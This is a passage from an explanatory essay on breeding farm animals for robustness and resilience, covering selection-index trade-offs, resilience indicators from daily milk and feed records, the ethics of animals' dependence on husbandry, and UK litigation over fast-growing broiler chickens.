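This approach needs reliable records from many animals, and husbandry can spoil those records, as when farmers use hormones to set a cow's insemination date. Disease resistance is especially difficult. *Prediction of disease resilience of pigs using multi-omics data* notes that breeding candidates usually grow up in very healthy herds, and that predictions of resilience are often less accurate than predictions of production. Genomic prediction helps because a company can use records on infected animals to judge a healthy candidate. A single marker can sometimes be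 informative too, and *Selection for Resilience in Livestock Production Systems* cites one that explains up to 15% of the genetic variation in pigs' response to the PRRS virus.

An index also protects only the traits on its list, or traits closely correlated with them. Selection can still damage something that nobody recorded.

### What the weights decide

Putting survival in an index does not guarantee that it will improve. Suppose a breeder knows every animal's breeding values for production and survival exactly, and the genetic correlation between them is $r = -0.4$. The index gives production a weight of 1 and survival a weight of $w$, with both traits measured in genetic standard deviations. If the chosen parents average one standard deviation above the mean on the index, the gains per generation are

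$$\Delta_{\text{production}} = \frac{1 + wr}{\sqrt{1 + w^2 + 2wr}} \qquad \Delta_{\text{survival}} = \frac{w + r}{\sqrt{1 + w^2 + 2wr}}$$

| Weight on survival | Production | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | -0.40 |
| 0.2 | +0.98 | -0.21 |
| 0.4 | +0.92 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.75 | +0.31 |
| 1.0 | +0.55 | +0.55 |

Survival falls if its weight in the breeding goal is below 0.4, holds steady at 0.4 and rises if the weight is higher. The breeder can nearly halve the decline by giving up 2% of the production gain and stop it by giving up 8%. Raising survival as fast as production means giving up 45%.

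Breeders usually set the weights by profit. If one standard deviation of production is worth €10 per animal and one of survival €3, the most profitable index gives survival a weight of 0.3 relative to production, and survival still falls by 0.11 per generation. A company using this index could truthfully say that it selects for survival. Such a decline is more likely when husbandry is cheap, for example when farmers can control a disease with a cheap antibiotic.

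Breeders can only estimate breeding values, and their estimates are usually less accurate for survival than for production. Suppose the accuracy (the correlation between estimated and true breeding values) is 0.7 for production and 0.4 for survival. Holding survival steady then reduces the production gain by 27%. If the accuracy for survival drops to 0.2, it reduces the gain by half. Better survival records therefore let a company maintain robustness while giving up less production gain.

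The correlation of -0.4 is invented, but such trade-offs do occur. Kašná, Zavadilová and Vařeka (2025) found in *Genetic Evaluation of Resilience Indicators in Holstein Cows* that Czech Holsteins with better resilience, judged by how much their daily milk varied, tended to give less milk. *Opportunities to Improve Resilience in Animal Breeding Programs* treats the correlation between growth and resilience in pigs as unknown and works through both a favourable and an unfavourable value of 0.25.

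### Selecting for a flatter slope

Knap preferred to breed for robustness through the reaction norm. The breeder estimates the level and slope of each animal's reaction norm, and selects for a high level and a flat slope together. The breeder doesn't need a separate record for each disease or stress, because herd averages reflect all of them.

Genomic prediction of resilience requires relatives in many different environments. Ghaderi Zefreh, Doeschl-Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested this in simulated sheep in *Exploring the value of genomic predictions to simultaneously improve production potential*. When the best families lived on the best farms, the accuracy for production potential fell from 0.41 to 0.32, and the estimates of resilience became too favourable. That pattern is common in practice, since well-run farms can also afford the best semen. Conditions also vary within a farm, and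 when each simulated flock covered half of the full range, the accuracy for resilience fell from 0.35 to 0.21.

The slope describes only the trait the breeder plots. Selecting for a flat milk curve could favour cows that burn their body fat, so breeders would still need records of health and fertility.

High producers also tend to have steeper slopes. Rauw and Gomez-Raya review an analysis of DNA markers in which the genetic correlation between production and sensitivity was 0.55 to 0.88. But some genes affected only one trait, and a few candidate genes raised production while lowering sensitivity. Breeders could use such genes to improve both.

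Mulder (2016), in *Genomic Selection Improves Response to Selection in Resilience*, calculated what different breeding programmes could achieve. He valued a gain in the worst environment about four times as highly as the same gain in the best one. Without such a difference, a flatter slope has no economic value if good and bad conditions are equally common, because the farmer's losses in good conditions cancel the gains in bad ones.

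In Mulder's calculations, traditional programmes that relied on records from siblings or offspring made animals more sensitive to their environment, even though the breeding goal favoured performance in poor environments. This was partly because they also used records from the nucleus, where conditions were best. Genomic selection, with 5,000 recorded and genotyped animals spread across all the environments, reduced sensitivity. At a heritability of 0.3, it increased genetic progress by 60% in poor environments and 17% in good ones, compared with selection on sibling records.

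These results assume that performance in average conditions and the slope are genetically unrelated. When the correlation between them was 0.5, which is closer to what the marker analysis found, even genomic selection made more progress in good environments than in bad ones. The difference was smaller with records from a million animals. Mulder also assumed that the markers captured all the genetic variation, which real markers don't. He warned that the method could not improve resilience if all the records came from elite farms without disease outbreaks or other disturbances.

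### Where the records come from

Ghaderi Zefreh and colleagues also simulated ten generations of selection with a genetic correlation of -0.5 between production potential and resilience. In their model,

$$\text{performance} = \text{potential} + X \times \text{resilience}$$

where $X$ is the level of challenge, from 0 in ideal conditions to 2 in the worst. Resilience started at -3, so an average animal with a potential of 10 produced 10 in ideal conditions and 4 in the worst. Selecting only for potential raised it to 11.4 but made resilience worse. Selecting only for resilience improved it to -1.7 but lowered potential.

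Ghaderi Zefreh and colleagues found that when an ordinary evaluation ignored slopes and ranked animals on performance, the gains depended on which records it used. With records from the whole range of conditions, potential and resilience both improved by 0.78. Resilience did not improve when the records came only from the better half of conditions. When they came only from the worse half, resilience improved by 1.5 and potential by 0.35.

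A short calculation explains most of this. If the two traits have equal genetic variation, selecting on performance at challenge $X$ changes potential in proportion to $1 - 0.5X$ and resilience in proportion to $X - 0.5$. Over the whole range, the average challenge was 1, so the two gains are equal. In the better half it was 0.5, so resilience does not change. In the worse half it was 1.5, so resilience gains four times as much as potential.

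By the same formula, resilience would get worse if the average challenge were below 0.5, as it might be in a very clean nucleus. A company could therefore improve robustness a lot by collecting ordinary performance records on worse farms, even if it never estimated a slope. Slopes matter most when records come only from good farms, where an index based on slopes could still improve resilience by up to 0.7.

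### What breeding programmes have achieved

Dairy cattle provide the best evidence that breeders can reverse a decline. UW-Madison Extension dates the turning point in US Holsteins' genetic merit for fertility to 2002, a year before fertility entered the US index, so adding fertility can't have started the recovery. Adding productive life in 1994 may have contributed, because farmers cull cows that don't conceive, so bulls with fertile daughters would have scored better. Milk yield stayed in the index throughout. The New Zealand experiment with heifers of high and low genetic merit for fertility supports the same conclusion more directly, because the two groups had similar merit for milk.

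The evidence for pigs is weaker. *A Life Cycle Assessment Study of the Impacts of Pig Breeding* covers 11 years of genetic trends at the breeding company PIC, including trends in deaths among suckling and growing pigs. PIC calculates these trends from the same breeding values it uses to choose parents, so an error in its model could distort both its choice of parents and its measure of progress.

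*Genetic parameters and litter trait trends of Danish pigs in South Vietnam* reports a genetic trend in piglets born alive of 0.043 a year in both Landrace and Yorkshire sows. The trend in piglets weaned was only 0.023 in Landrace and 0.020 in Yorkshire. About half of the genetic gain in live births was therefore missing at weaning, so survival did not keep pace with litter size. Fostering may have affected the weaning figures, and the yearly changes are small.

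Researchers could check a company's claims with frozen semen. Canario, Bidanel and Rydhmer (2014), in *Genetic trends in maternal and neonatal behaviors*, inseminated modern French sows with semen from boars born in 1977 or 1998, continued breeding each group, and compared the resulting sows in the same type of farrowing crate. They doubled the measured differences between the groups because half of each group's genes came from the modern sows. A similar comparison of boars from before and after a company added survival to its breeding goal would show whether the change had worked.

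There is even less independent evidence for poultry. Hendrix Genetics' *Selecting for improved animal welfare contributes to more sustainable production of eggs* describes a shift in emphasis from egg numbers to hen health, but it is a company statement and gives no figures for the genetic trend. In broilers, the experimental dwarf line bred for health and reproduction coped well with free feeding, but the dwarf gene may explain much of that.

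Rauw and Gomez-Raya report that in 2012 Britain's Farm Animal Welfare Council, an official advisory body, congratulated breeding companies on including robustness and health in their goals, but still saw poor welfare associated with high production.

### Tougher animals and poor housing

Some critics worry that breeding for robustness could prolong bad housing. If an animal copes with crowding or dirt, the farmer has less reason to fix either. Suppose 10 of every 100 hens die in a poor barn, and better housing would halve the deaths, saving five hens. If breeding first cuts the deaths to four, the same improvement saves only two, so it is worth 60% less to the farmer.

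Still, the tougher hens would have fewer deaths in the old barn (four) than the original hens would in the better one (five). Opposing the breeding to keep up pressure for better housing would mean letting hens die for a reform that might never come. The objection is stronger for harms that don't show up in deaths or egg numbers. A hen that stays healthy in a bare, crowded barn may still have nowhere to perch or dust-bathe.

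Advocates of breeding hens for robustness reply that they want birds suited to an appropriate husbandry system, and that selection should restore abilities the birds need to cope with their surroundings. By this standard, a change that only removes a symptom doesn't make a bird robust. Blind hens, for example, don't peck each other's feathers, but they aren't robust. Selection on behaviour needs particular care, because an animal that looks docile may be too frightened to move.

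The reply is convincing about which traits to select for, but it doesn't restore the farmer's incentive to improve the barn. Breeders also can't use breeding values to work out which housing is appropriate. Rauw and Gomez-Raya would rather rely on laws based on ethics than on what consumers will pay for. If such laws set minimum standards for space, litter and perches according to what hens need, farmers would have to meet those standards no matter how few birds died without them.

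## Measuring resilience from daily records

To select for robustness, breeders need to know which animals cope well, but farmers record few of the things that upset an animal. A farmer may write down a case of mastitis, but probably not the day the silage was mouldy or the night a cow was too hot to eat. Milking robots and electronic feeders help because they record each animal's milk yield or feed intake every day. An ill or stressed animal usually eats and produces less, so a breeder who can estimate what it should have produced can look for dips below that level without knowing what caused them. These dips measure resilience, which is only one part of robustness.

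### From milk yields to three numbers

The breeder first cleans the data. Cows visit a milking robot when they like, so the first milking of the day may include milk from the night before. In *Mapping genes for resilient dairy cows*, Keßler, Zölch and colleagues (2025) divided that milking between the two days. They dropped days when a farm milked unusually many or few cows, and the days on either side of any gap in a cow's record. They also required records for at least half the period from day 10 to day 305 of the lactation.

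Such rules remove errors, but they may also remove records of illness. A cow's records can have a gap because the farmer is treating her and milking her separately, and a cow that dies in the second month never gets a score.

The next step is to fit a curve for the expected yield, which rises for some weeks after calving and then slowly falls. Subtracting the expected yield from the actual yield on day $t$ gives the deviation $d_t$. Three indicators summarise the deviations over $n$ days, where $\bar{d}$ is their average:

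$$\text{log variance} = \ln\left(\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(d_t-\bar{d})^2}{n-1}\right)$$

$$\text{autocorrelation} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}(d_t-\bar{d})(d_{t+1}-\bar{d})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(d_t-\bar{d})^2}$$

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(d_t-\bar{d})^3}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(d_t-\bar{d})^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

Suppose two cows should each give 30 kg a day, and both actually average 29 kg over ten days.

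| Hypothetical yield (kg) on day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow A | 29 | 30 | 30 | 28 | 29 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 29 | 28 |
| Cow B | 31 | 31 | 30 | 26 | 24 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

Both cows have an average deviation of -1 kg. Cow A's squared distances from that average add up to 6, so her variance is 6/9, or 0.67. Cow B's add up to 64, so her variance is 64/9, or 7.11. To get the autocorrelation, we multiply each day's distance from the average by the next day's and add up the products, which gives 0 for Cow A and 41 for Cow B. We then divide by each cow's sum of squared distances, 6 and 64, to get autocorrelations of 0 and 0.64.

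| | Log variance | Autocorrelation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow A | -0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow B | 1.96 | 0.64 | -0.85 |

*Opportunities to Improve Resilience in Animal Breeding Programs* proposes how to interpret each number. A high variance means disturbances affect the animal strongly, for a long time, or both. An autocorrelation near +1 means slow recovery, because one bad day follows another, while a value near 0 means the animal recovers quickly or was never affected. A negative autocorrelation can mean the animal overshoots as it recovers. Negative skewness means the large deviations are mostly dips. By all three measures, Cow A is more resilient.

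Only the autocorrelation depends on the order of the days. If we shuffled Cow B's yields, her variance and skewness would stay the same. Only the skewness distinguishes dips from peaks, so a cow that rose 5 kg above her usual level for a few days could have the same variance and autocorrelation as Cow B. But the skewness is calculated from cubed deviations, so a few extreme days can change it a lot.

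The same paper cites an estimated genetic correlation of 0.76 between sensitivity to everyday disturbances within a farm and sensitivity to differences between environments, measured as the slope of the reaction norm. If this correlation holds widely, cows with steady yields should also tend to cope better when conditions worsen for the whole herd.

### What cows inherit

Poppe's 2022 doctoral thesis at Wageningen University, *Genetic improvement of resilience in dairy cattle using longitudinal data*, estimated heritabilities of 0.21 for the variance and 0.09 for the autocorrelation. *Body Weight Deviations as Indicator for Resilience in Layer Chickens* cites an estimate from Poppe's work of only 0.01 for the skewness. Low heritability matters less when a bull has many daughters. With 100 recorded daughters, the accuracy of his breeding value would be about 0.92 for the variance, 0.83 for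 the autocorrelation and 0.45 for the skewness.

Poppe found that cows with genetically low variance in daily milk yield tended to have better health, fertility and longevity, and lost less milk during disturbances. Low autocorrelation was associated with faster recovery. Variance was also associated with a cow's lifetime profit. Results were less consistent when Poppe used daily step counts instead of milk yield. Low variance in steps was genetically linked to worse health, so low variance doesn't indicate resilience in every trait.

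Studies from 2025 also found that the variance is more heritable than the other indicators, but their estimates were lower. Kašná and colleagues analysed 329,589 of about two million milk records from ten Czech farms, covering 3,080 Holsteins between days 50 and 150 of lactation. Heritability ranged from 0.02 for skewness to 0.13 for log variance. Keßler and colleagues analysed Holsteins, Fleckvieh and Brown Swiss from 48 German farms. Most of their heritability estimates for the variance were between 0.10 and 0.15 in all three breeds, while those for the autocorrelation ranged from 0.03 to 0.12 and were rarely significant.

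In the Czech data, sires whose daughters had steadier yields tended to have better breeding values for fertility and for resistance to mastitis and claw lesions. But a low autocorrelation was associated with poorer fertility, and the link between resilience and longevity was unfavourable. The longevity result is hard to interpret because the published Czech index mixes longevity with fertility, udder depth and other traits.

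*A Bio-Economic Evaluation of Var, LnVar, and r-Auto Resilience Indicators* supports a link between greater resilience and longer life. The Czech cows that were most resilient by log variance gave 7% less milk per lactation than the least resilient (10,783 kg against 11,533 kg) but lasted for 21% more lactations (3.02 against 2.50). However, farmers choose which cows to cull, so longer lives are not purely a sign of better health.

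CRV, a Dutch and Flemish cattle breeders' cooperative, uses two related traits. Stability depends on the number of disturbances in a cow's lactation, and recovery on how long she takes to get over them. *Breeding for resilience in the Netherlands and Flanders* (Meijer, 2024) gives heritabilities of 0.06 to 0.09 for stability and 0.04 to 0.07 for recovery for cows milked by robots. The table shows the two traits' genetic correlations with other traits. Positive correlations with health, fertility or longevity are favourable.

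| | Stability | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Milk production | -0.36 | -0.14 |
| Udder health | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Resistance to ketosis | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Longevity | 0.33 | -0.06 |
| Fertility | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Claw health | 0.14 | -0.03 |

Meijer reports that existing health traits and longevity explain 55% of the variance in resilience, and counts the other 45% as added value. Some of it may be, but it could also include any other inherited reason for an uneven milk yield, such as irregular visits to the milking robot.

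### Breeds and the farms that keep them

*Differences across herds with different dairy breeds in daily milk yield* (Adriaens, Bonekamp and colleagues, 2023) compares Holsteins with other breeds in their first lactation, using data from Dutch milking robots. After correction for yield, six breeds, including Jerseys and Dutch Friesians, had a lower log variance than Holsteins. Five breeds differed from Holsteins in autocorrelation, but some had higher values and others lower.

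These differences may come from the farms. The 256 purebred Dutch Friesians lived in only eight herds, and the 665 Jerseys in 32. The researchers could not separate the effects of breed and herd because too few farms kept several breeds.

They also compared about 180 herds where Holstein ancestry was below 50% with a similar number where it was above 99%. Cows in the herds with less Holstein ancestry had more dips, but shorter and shallower ones. The researchers suggest that the specialised Holstein farms prevent most disturbances, so their cows are less prepared for those that still occur.

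A comparison within one breed gives this explanation some support. Purebred Holsteins took an average of 10 days to reach the bottom of a dip and 12 to recover on the farms with few Holsteins, compared with 13 and 15 on the specialised farms. The farm therefore probably accounts for part of the difference, although the two groups of Holsteins may also have differed genetically. They also differed in yield, at 24.4 kg a day against 29.0 kg.

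### Large swings and long illnesses

High-yielding cows tend to have larger swings because they have more milk to lose. If Cow B's actual and expected daily yields both doubled, her variance would be four times as large. Her log variance would rise by 1.39 even though she lost the same percentage of her milk. Selecting for a low log variance without correcting for this would favour low-yielding cows.

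*Potential for quantifying general environmental resilience of dairy cattle in sub-Saharan Africa* describes a correction that divides each deviation by the expected yield. Adriaens and colleagues instead adjusted for yield statistically. Either method can overcorrect, because high-yielding cows may also be genetically more sensitive, and the adjustment may hide some of that sensitivity.

The genetic correlation between yield and the log variance can also be negative. *Genetic Relationships Among Resilience, Fertility and Milk Production Traits* reports correlations of -0.25 and -0.81 for two versions of the log variance among crossbred cows in sub-Saharan Africa. Higher-yielding cows there tended to have steadier yields, so a correction that suits Dutch herds may not suit African ones.

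Another problem is that the breeder has to estimate the expected curve from the same records that contain the dips. In an early version of the method, Poppe used a 21-day moving median. Suppose a cow gives 30 kg a day, falls ill, and gives 24 kg a day until she recovers. If she is ill for ten days, healthy days make up most of the 21 days around any date, so the median stays at 30 kg and the whole dip counts. If she is ill for 11 days or more, the median falls to 24 kg on every day of her illness, so all her deviations are zero and she looks perfectly steady.

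In later methods, bad days pull the fitted curve down less. Adriaens and colleagues used a smooth curve, proposed by Poppe and colleagues, that runs above about 70% of the daily yields. Wang, Brito and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring milk loss and variability during environmental perturbations across lactation stages*, fitted a curve to each Chinese Holstein's lactation, removed days far below it, and repeated this until no such days remained.

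Wang and colleagues counted a disturbance when a cow's milk yield stayed below her curve for at least ten days and fell below 90% of it at least once. Cows averaged 3.73 disturbances per lactation and lost 267 kg of milk. Each disturbance lasted about 20 days, so together they took up about 74 days, or a quarter of the lactation. But only 8,935 of 22,366 lactations passed the later checks, one of which excluded lactations that the curve fitted poorly, so some of the most disturbed cows may have been excluded.

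Even a good curve can't reveal an illness that lasts the whole lactation, because the cow has no healthy days for comparison.

### Too little to respond to

A steady yield can mean that a cow copes well with disturbances or that she hasn't had any. Suppose a resilient cow loses 3 kg of milk on each disturbed day and a sensitive one loses 6 kg, and ordinary variation gives both a variance of 2 in daily yield. If 20% of days are disturbed, their total variances are 3.4 and 7.8, and the breeder can easily tell them apart. If only 1% are disturbed, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, and the resilient cow would look more sensitive than the other if her ordinary variance were 2.5 instead of 2.

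Dairy breeders can partly avoid this problem because they judge bulls by their daughters on ordinary farms. Pig companies select breeding animals in biosecure nucleus herds, where disease, the most important disturbance, is nearly absent. They already record their boars' daily feed intake, so an indicator based on those records would cost them very little.

Madad and colleagues tested this idea in *Daily feed intake patterns of purebred nucleus boars as genetic indicators* (2025), using feeder records from 27,880 boars in five Landrace and Large White populations belonging to two companies. They fitted a straight line to each boar's daily intake as he aged and calculated three indicators from the deviations. The square root of the deviations' standard deviation, which measures the size of the swings, had a heritability of 0.13. The heritability was 0.08 for the autocorrelation and 0.06 for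 the skewness.

The researchers compared the boars' indicators with the performance of 1,818 crossbred barrows (castrated males) from the same lines in a natural disease challenge, which exposes pigs to a mix of infections like those on a badly affected farm instead of injecting them with one germ. They stocked a research barn in Quebec with sick pigs from neighbouring farms, which brought in several viruses, bacteria and parasites. Every three weeks, a new batch of 60 or 75 healthy weaned piglets arrived. They spent three weeks in quarantine and four in the infected nursery, then stayed in a finishing unit until they reached market weight. Each batch shared the nursery with the previous one for a week, which kept the infections going.

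The challenge was severe, and 28% of one company's pigs and 17% of the other's died in the nursery or finishing unit. The genetic correlation between the boars' growth in the nucleus and the crossbreds' growth averaged only 0.37 in the finishing unit and was 0.21 in the infected nursery.

If steady eating in the nucleus were a sign of disease resilience, boars with large swings in feed intake should have had crossbred relatives that grew more slowly and needed more treatment. The table gives the average genetic correlations for two of the indicators.

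| Crossbreds in the infected barn | Size of boars' swings | Skewness in boars |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the nursery | 0.05 | -0.03 |
| Growth in the finishing unit | 0.38 | -0.21 |
| Treatments in the nursery | -0.09 | 0.15 |
| Treatments overall | -0.57 | -0.37 |

The size of the swings had almost no correlation with growth or treatments in the nursery, and its correlation with deaths averaged 0.01. Its two larger correlations were in the wrong direction, with larger swings going with faster growth and fewer treatments. Skewness had a correlation of -0.68 with deaths in the nursery, but only -0.05 with deaths over the whole challenge. Estimates for the autocorrelation varied widely between populations and mostly averaged close to zero.

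Appetite may explain some of the wrong signs. In the nucleus, the genetic correlations of swing size with growth and feed intake ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 across populations, so a company that selected boars for small swings would mostly have been choosing boars that ate less.

Swing size also seems to be a different trait in the two places, since the genetic correlation between the boars' swings and the crossbreds' was only about 0.36. Earlier studies of pigs in the same infected barn found that those with larger swings in feeding tended to need more treatment and die more often, with genetic correlations of up to 0.59 for treatment and 0.69 for death. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that daily feeding records can reveal disease resilience when the pigs are exposed to disease.

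Nucleus records may still be useful despite the study's results. With only 1,818 crossbreds, the margins of error were wide, and one correlation had a standard error of 3.35, although a correlation can't exceed 1. A smaller earlier study had found that boars with larger swings in the nucleus had offspring that died more often in a disease challenge. Madad and colleagues also lacked data on how long the boars spent eating, which had been a better indicator than intake in the infected barn. They concluded that the indicators were not ready for use in selection. For now, a company that wants disease-resilient pigs has to record relatives that have been exposed to disease.

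### Who uses the measures

In 2022, Wang and colleagues wrote that no national dairy breeding goal included resilience. CRV has published resilience breeding values for bulls in the Netherlands and Flanders since April 2024. It calculates them from a database of more than five billion milk records. According to WHFF's *Breeding for resilience in the Netherlands and Flanders* (2023), a presentation to the world Holstein federation, the index is

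$$\text{resilience} = 100 + 0.30(\text{recovery} - 100) + 0.91(\text{stability} - 100)$$

Avoiding dips therefore counts about three times as much as recovering from them. Breeding values for each trait average 100, with a standard deviation of 4. Meijer reports that cows with a breeding value of 92 have 4.8 disturbances per lactation and take 14 days to recover, while cows at 108 have 2.4 and take 7 days. The gap may exaggerate what their calves will inherit, because a cow's own records, including any effects of good luck, can contribute to her breeding value.

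WHFF also reports that the resilience of Holstein bulls born since 2005 has improved genetically, even though resilience is unfavourably correlated with milk yield. It attributes the improvement to the favourable correlations between resilience and health traits.

Pig companies are still at the research stage. In *Disentangling the dynamics of energy allocation to develop a proxy for robustness*, Lenoir, Flatres-Grall and colleagues (2023) used daily weights and feed intakes from 5,848 boars at a testing station of the French breeding company AXIOM. They estimated the share of its available energy each pig put into growth every day, and treated a steady share as a sign of robustness. The heritability of this steadiness was 0.05. Steadier pigs grew faster but needed more feed per kilogram of growth, so a company selecting hard for feed efficiency could make its pigs less steady. The boars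 spent five weeks in quarantine and came from herds that met AXIOM's health requirements, so the company would still need to check whether steadier pigs also cope better on dirtier farms.

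## Is permanent dependence on husbandry acceptable?

Breeders can select for resilience, but they usually give up some output to do so. A farmer with good fans, rations and veterinary care could reasonably ask why anyone should accept that loss. If the animals are comfortable, it may not matter that they would do badly without help.

### The case for accepting it

Domestic animals have depended on people for thousands of years. Most sheep need shearing, and hens need a house or a fence to keep foxes out. People depend on glasses and vaccines, and few people think a short-sighted person's life is worse because it would go badly without an optician. One view, then, is that a need does harm only when it goes unmet, so a heat-sensitive cow is no worse off than a hardy one as long as fans keep her cool.

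High output also has benefits beyond the farm. Every animal needs feed to maintain its body, and a productive animal spreads that feed over more milk or meat. In the earlier energy budget, the cow producing 40 kg of milk a day needed 6.5 MJ of feed per kilogram, and the one producing 20 kg needed 8.1 MJ. On the same modern diet, the 2001 broilers needed 24% less feed per kilogram of growth than the 1957 ones. Less feed generally means less land and lower emissions per kilogram. The saving shrinks if we count the heifers that replace infertile cows, or if the productive animal eats grain while the hardier one grazes land that can't grow crops.

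Changing the breed also doesn't guarantee a better life. A slow-growing broiler in a dirty, crowded barn is badly off too, and she spends longer there. At the growth rates discussed earlier, producing each kilogram of chicken takes about a quarter more days in the barn.

Food companies have recently used a similar argument. In *Row breaks out over ‘disastrous’ chicken welfare plan*, Webb (2026) reports that 18 brands left the Better Chicken Commitment, an industry pledge that included moving away from fast-growing breeds. A poultry vet who supported them argued that focusing on breed could mean neglecting shed conditions, bird management and staff training.

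The evidence suggests that breed matters more than this argument implies. The High Court's judgment on fast-growing chickens, *The Humane League UK v Secretary of State* (2023), describes a study of commercial flocks that differed in both breed and stocking density. Slower-growing breeds improved welfare more than lower densities did. A Canadian study of more than 7,500 birds from 16 strains found that faster-growing birds were less active, had poorer mobility and had more sores on their feet and hocks, though it found no effect on mortality.

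### Objections to dependence

Husbandry can restore an animal's output without restoring its welfare. Broiler parents on rationed feed lay well but stay hungry. Someone who accepts dependence can reply that this is an objection to bad husbandry, and that good husbandry would keep the animal comfortable. But farmers see egg numbers every day and seldom measure hunger, so they are likely to keep practices that protect output whether or not those practices protect the animal.

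When support fails, the animals suffer first. Many British broilers died in the hot summer of 2022. A farmer can reduce the risk with alarms and a generator, and the remaining risk may be small on average. Suppose a ventilation failure kills a whole flock of 20,000 birds once in every 500 flocks. That averages 40 deaths per flock, compared with 800 from other causes at a normal mortality of 4%. But a heatwave can hit hundreds of farms at once, when electricity and repairs are hardest to get, so an average over ordinary years would understate the risk.

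Some support also harms other people, as antibiotics do when resistant bacteria spread. A tax or a limit on use can make the farmer bear more of that burden. This objection doesn't apply to every kind of support, since a farmer who limits a hen's feed doesn't harm the neighbours.

Good support also removes the pressure to correct the weakness, because an index based on profit then gives it little weight. Breeders can still select against the weakness while the support continues. For example, US Holsteins' genetic merit for fertility improved even though many herds used hormones. This works less well where the support hides the differences between animals, as planned caesareans do.

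Finally, farmers who can't afford the support these animals need can't make good use of them. They can keep hardier local breeds instead, but only if someone maintains and improves those breeds. Breeding companies have little reason to do that for customers with little money, so widespread dependence could leave poorer farmers with worse choices even if they never buy a dependent animal.

### Welfare and an animal's nature

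It is hard to say that breeding has harmed a particular animal. If a farmer had chosen different parents to avoid double muscling, a different calf would have been born, not the same Belgian Blue calf without the trait. So an ethical rule for breeding has to compare one kind of animal with another.

The philosopher Bernard Rollin proposed such a rule for genetic engineering and called it "conservation of welfare" in *Bad ethics, good ethics and the genetic engineering of animals in agriculture* (1996). His 1995 version, quoted in *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock* (Shriver, 2020), requires engineered animals to be "no worse off, in terms of suffering" than their parent stock.

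Whether selective breeding follows the rule depends on whether we hold care constant. In the hypothetical dairy herd described earlier, selection adds half a percentage point of lameness each year and better care removes it. No generation is worse off under the care it actually receives, so by that comparison the breeder has followed the rule. Under the same care, however, every generation would be slightly worse off than its parents.

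Comparing an animal with its parents makes sense for genetic engineering, which can introduce a new trait in one step. Selection works slowly, and a broiler hatched this year is hardly worse off than one hatched last year. To detect a gradual decline, we would have to compare today's birds with a fixed baseline, such as a control line, under the same care. By that standard, the 1991 broilers were worse off than the 1957 strain, with over four times the mortality.

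Rollin's rule limits suffering but allows large changes to an animal's *telos*, roughly the needs and interests that come with being a hen or a pig. *Beyond Welfare* (2004) summarises his position as allowing people to change an animal's telos if this doesn't harm its welfare. A breeder could therefore either give a hen what she needs or breed one that doesn't need it.

Blind hens are the usual test case for this view. They don't peck each other's feathers, so they might be better off than sighted hens in a crowded barn, but most people think it would be wrong to breed them on purpose. Thompson (2008), in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement*, found that attempts to justify this intuition tended to be fallacious or circular. He didn't conclude that farmers should breed blind hens, and he expected the puzzle to last.

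The example of blind hens is also a problem for anyone who thinks dependence itself makes high-output breeding wrong. A blind hen may need less protection from her flockmates than a sighted one, but few people would call her an improvement. The amount of help an animal needs is therefore a poor measure of whether breeders have treated it well.

Defenders of animal integrity think that breeders can wrong an animal by making it less whole or less able to look after itself, even if it never suffers. For them, a painless caesarean would not excuse breeding a cow that can't give birth without one. *Beyond Welfare* rejects the integrity argument but reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to dignity. It argues that we have a reason not to engineer animals so that they can't develop functions normal for their species, even if the change improves their welfare. Stronger reasons can outweigh this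 one.

The dignity argument fits some kinds of dependence better than others. Cattle can normally give birth, so the argument clearly applies to the Belgian Blue. Its implications are less clear for a Holstein that copes with 25°C but not 35°C, because cattle vary widely in heat tolerance and no particular temperature marks the normal limit.

Milligan (2022), in *Animal Telos and Preference Adaptation*, agrees that a pragmatic concern for welfare might justify changing an animal's telos, but argues that Rollin's approach leaves out some important harms. Kramer and Meijboom (2021) add that, in practice, it may be impossible to say whether a proposed change improves welfare until people have tested it and agreed on what welfare is.

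Ten Napel and colleagues write that farms can be designed either to control the environment and keep disturbances away from the animals, or to rely on the animals' capacity to adapt. Britain's Animal and Plant Health Agency faced this choice after the 2022 heat deaths. According to the High Court judgment, the agency thought a move to slower-growing breeds would be positive, and that the alternative was stricter environmental standards for fast-growing ones.

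Most farms need some control over the environment and some adaptability in their animals, because no breed can adapt to every disease and barns can't keep out every disturbance. Control suits threats that farmers can foresee and shut out, such as a known virus, while adaptability is more valuable against unexpected ones.

### What the law forbids

Since 1998, European Directive 98/58/EC, which sets minimum standards for farm animals, has banned breeding procedures that cause or are likely to cause suffering or injury. Another clause bans keeping an animal for farming unless one can reasonably expect, from its genotype or phenotype, that doing so won't harm its health or welfare. England copied both clauses into its 2007 regulations, where the clause on genotype is paragraph 29. Nobody has been prosecuted under paragraph 29, as the government acknowledged in the High Court.

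The Humane League UK, an animal charity, argued that paragraph 29 made it illegal to keep fast-growing broilers, and asked the courts to declare the government's policy of allowing them unlawful. The government argued that paragraph 29 covers only breeds that suffer however well farmers keep them. *Animal welfare* (2024), an account by the law firm Walker Morris, reports that the government gave the example of a chicken bred with no legs and said that broilers were nowhere near that.

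The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, and the charity lost its appeal the next year. But in *Humane League UK v Secretary of State* (2024), the Court of Appeal interpreted paragraph 29 in ways that could help a later case. The judges agreed with the government that the paragraph concerns only harm that better conditions can't mitigate. Courts must identify such harm by comparing the breed with animals of the same species bred differently, and minor or brief effects don't count. If a breed fails the test, however, its productivity is no defence. The judges also expected anyone keeping fast-growing chickens to know of the controversy and take some steps to learn about it.

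Invented figures show how the test could work.

| Hypothetical share of birds lame | Ordinary barn | Best possible barn |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing breed | 20% | 8% |
| Slower-growing breed | 8% | 3% |

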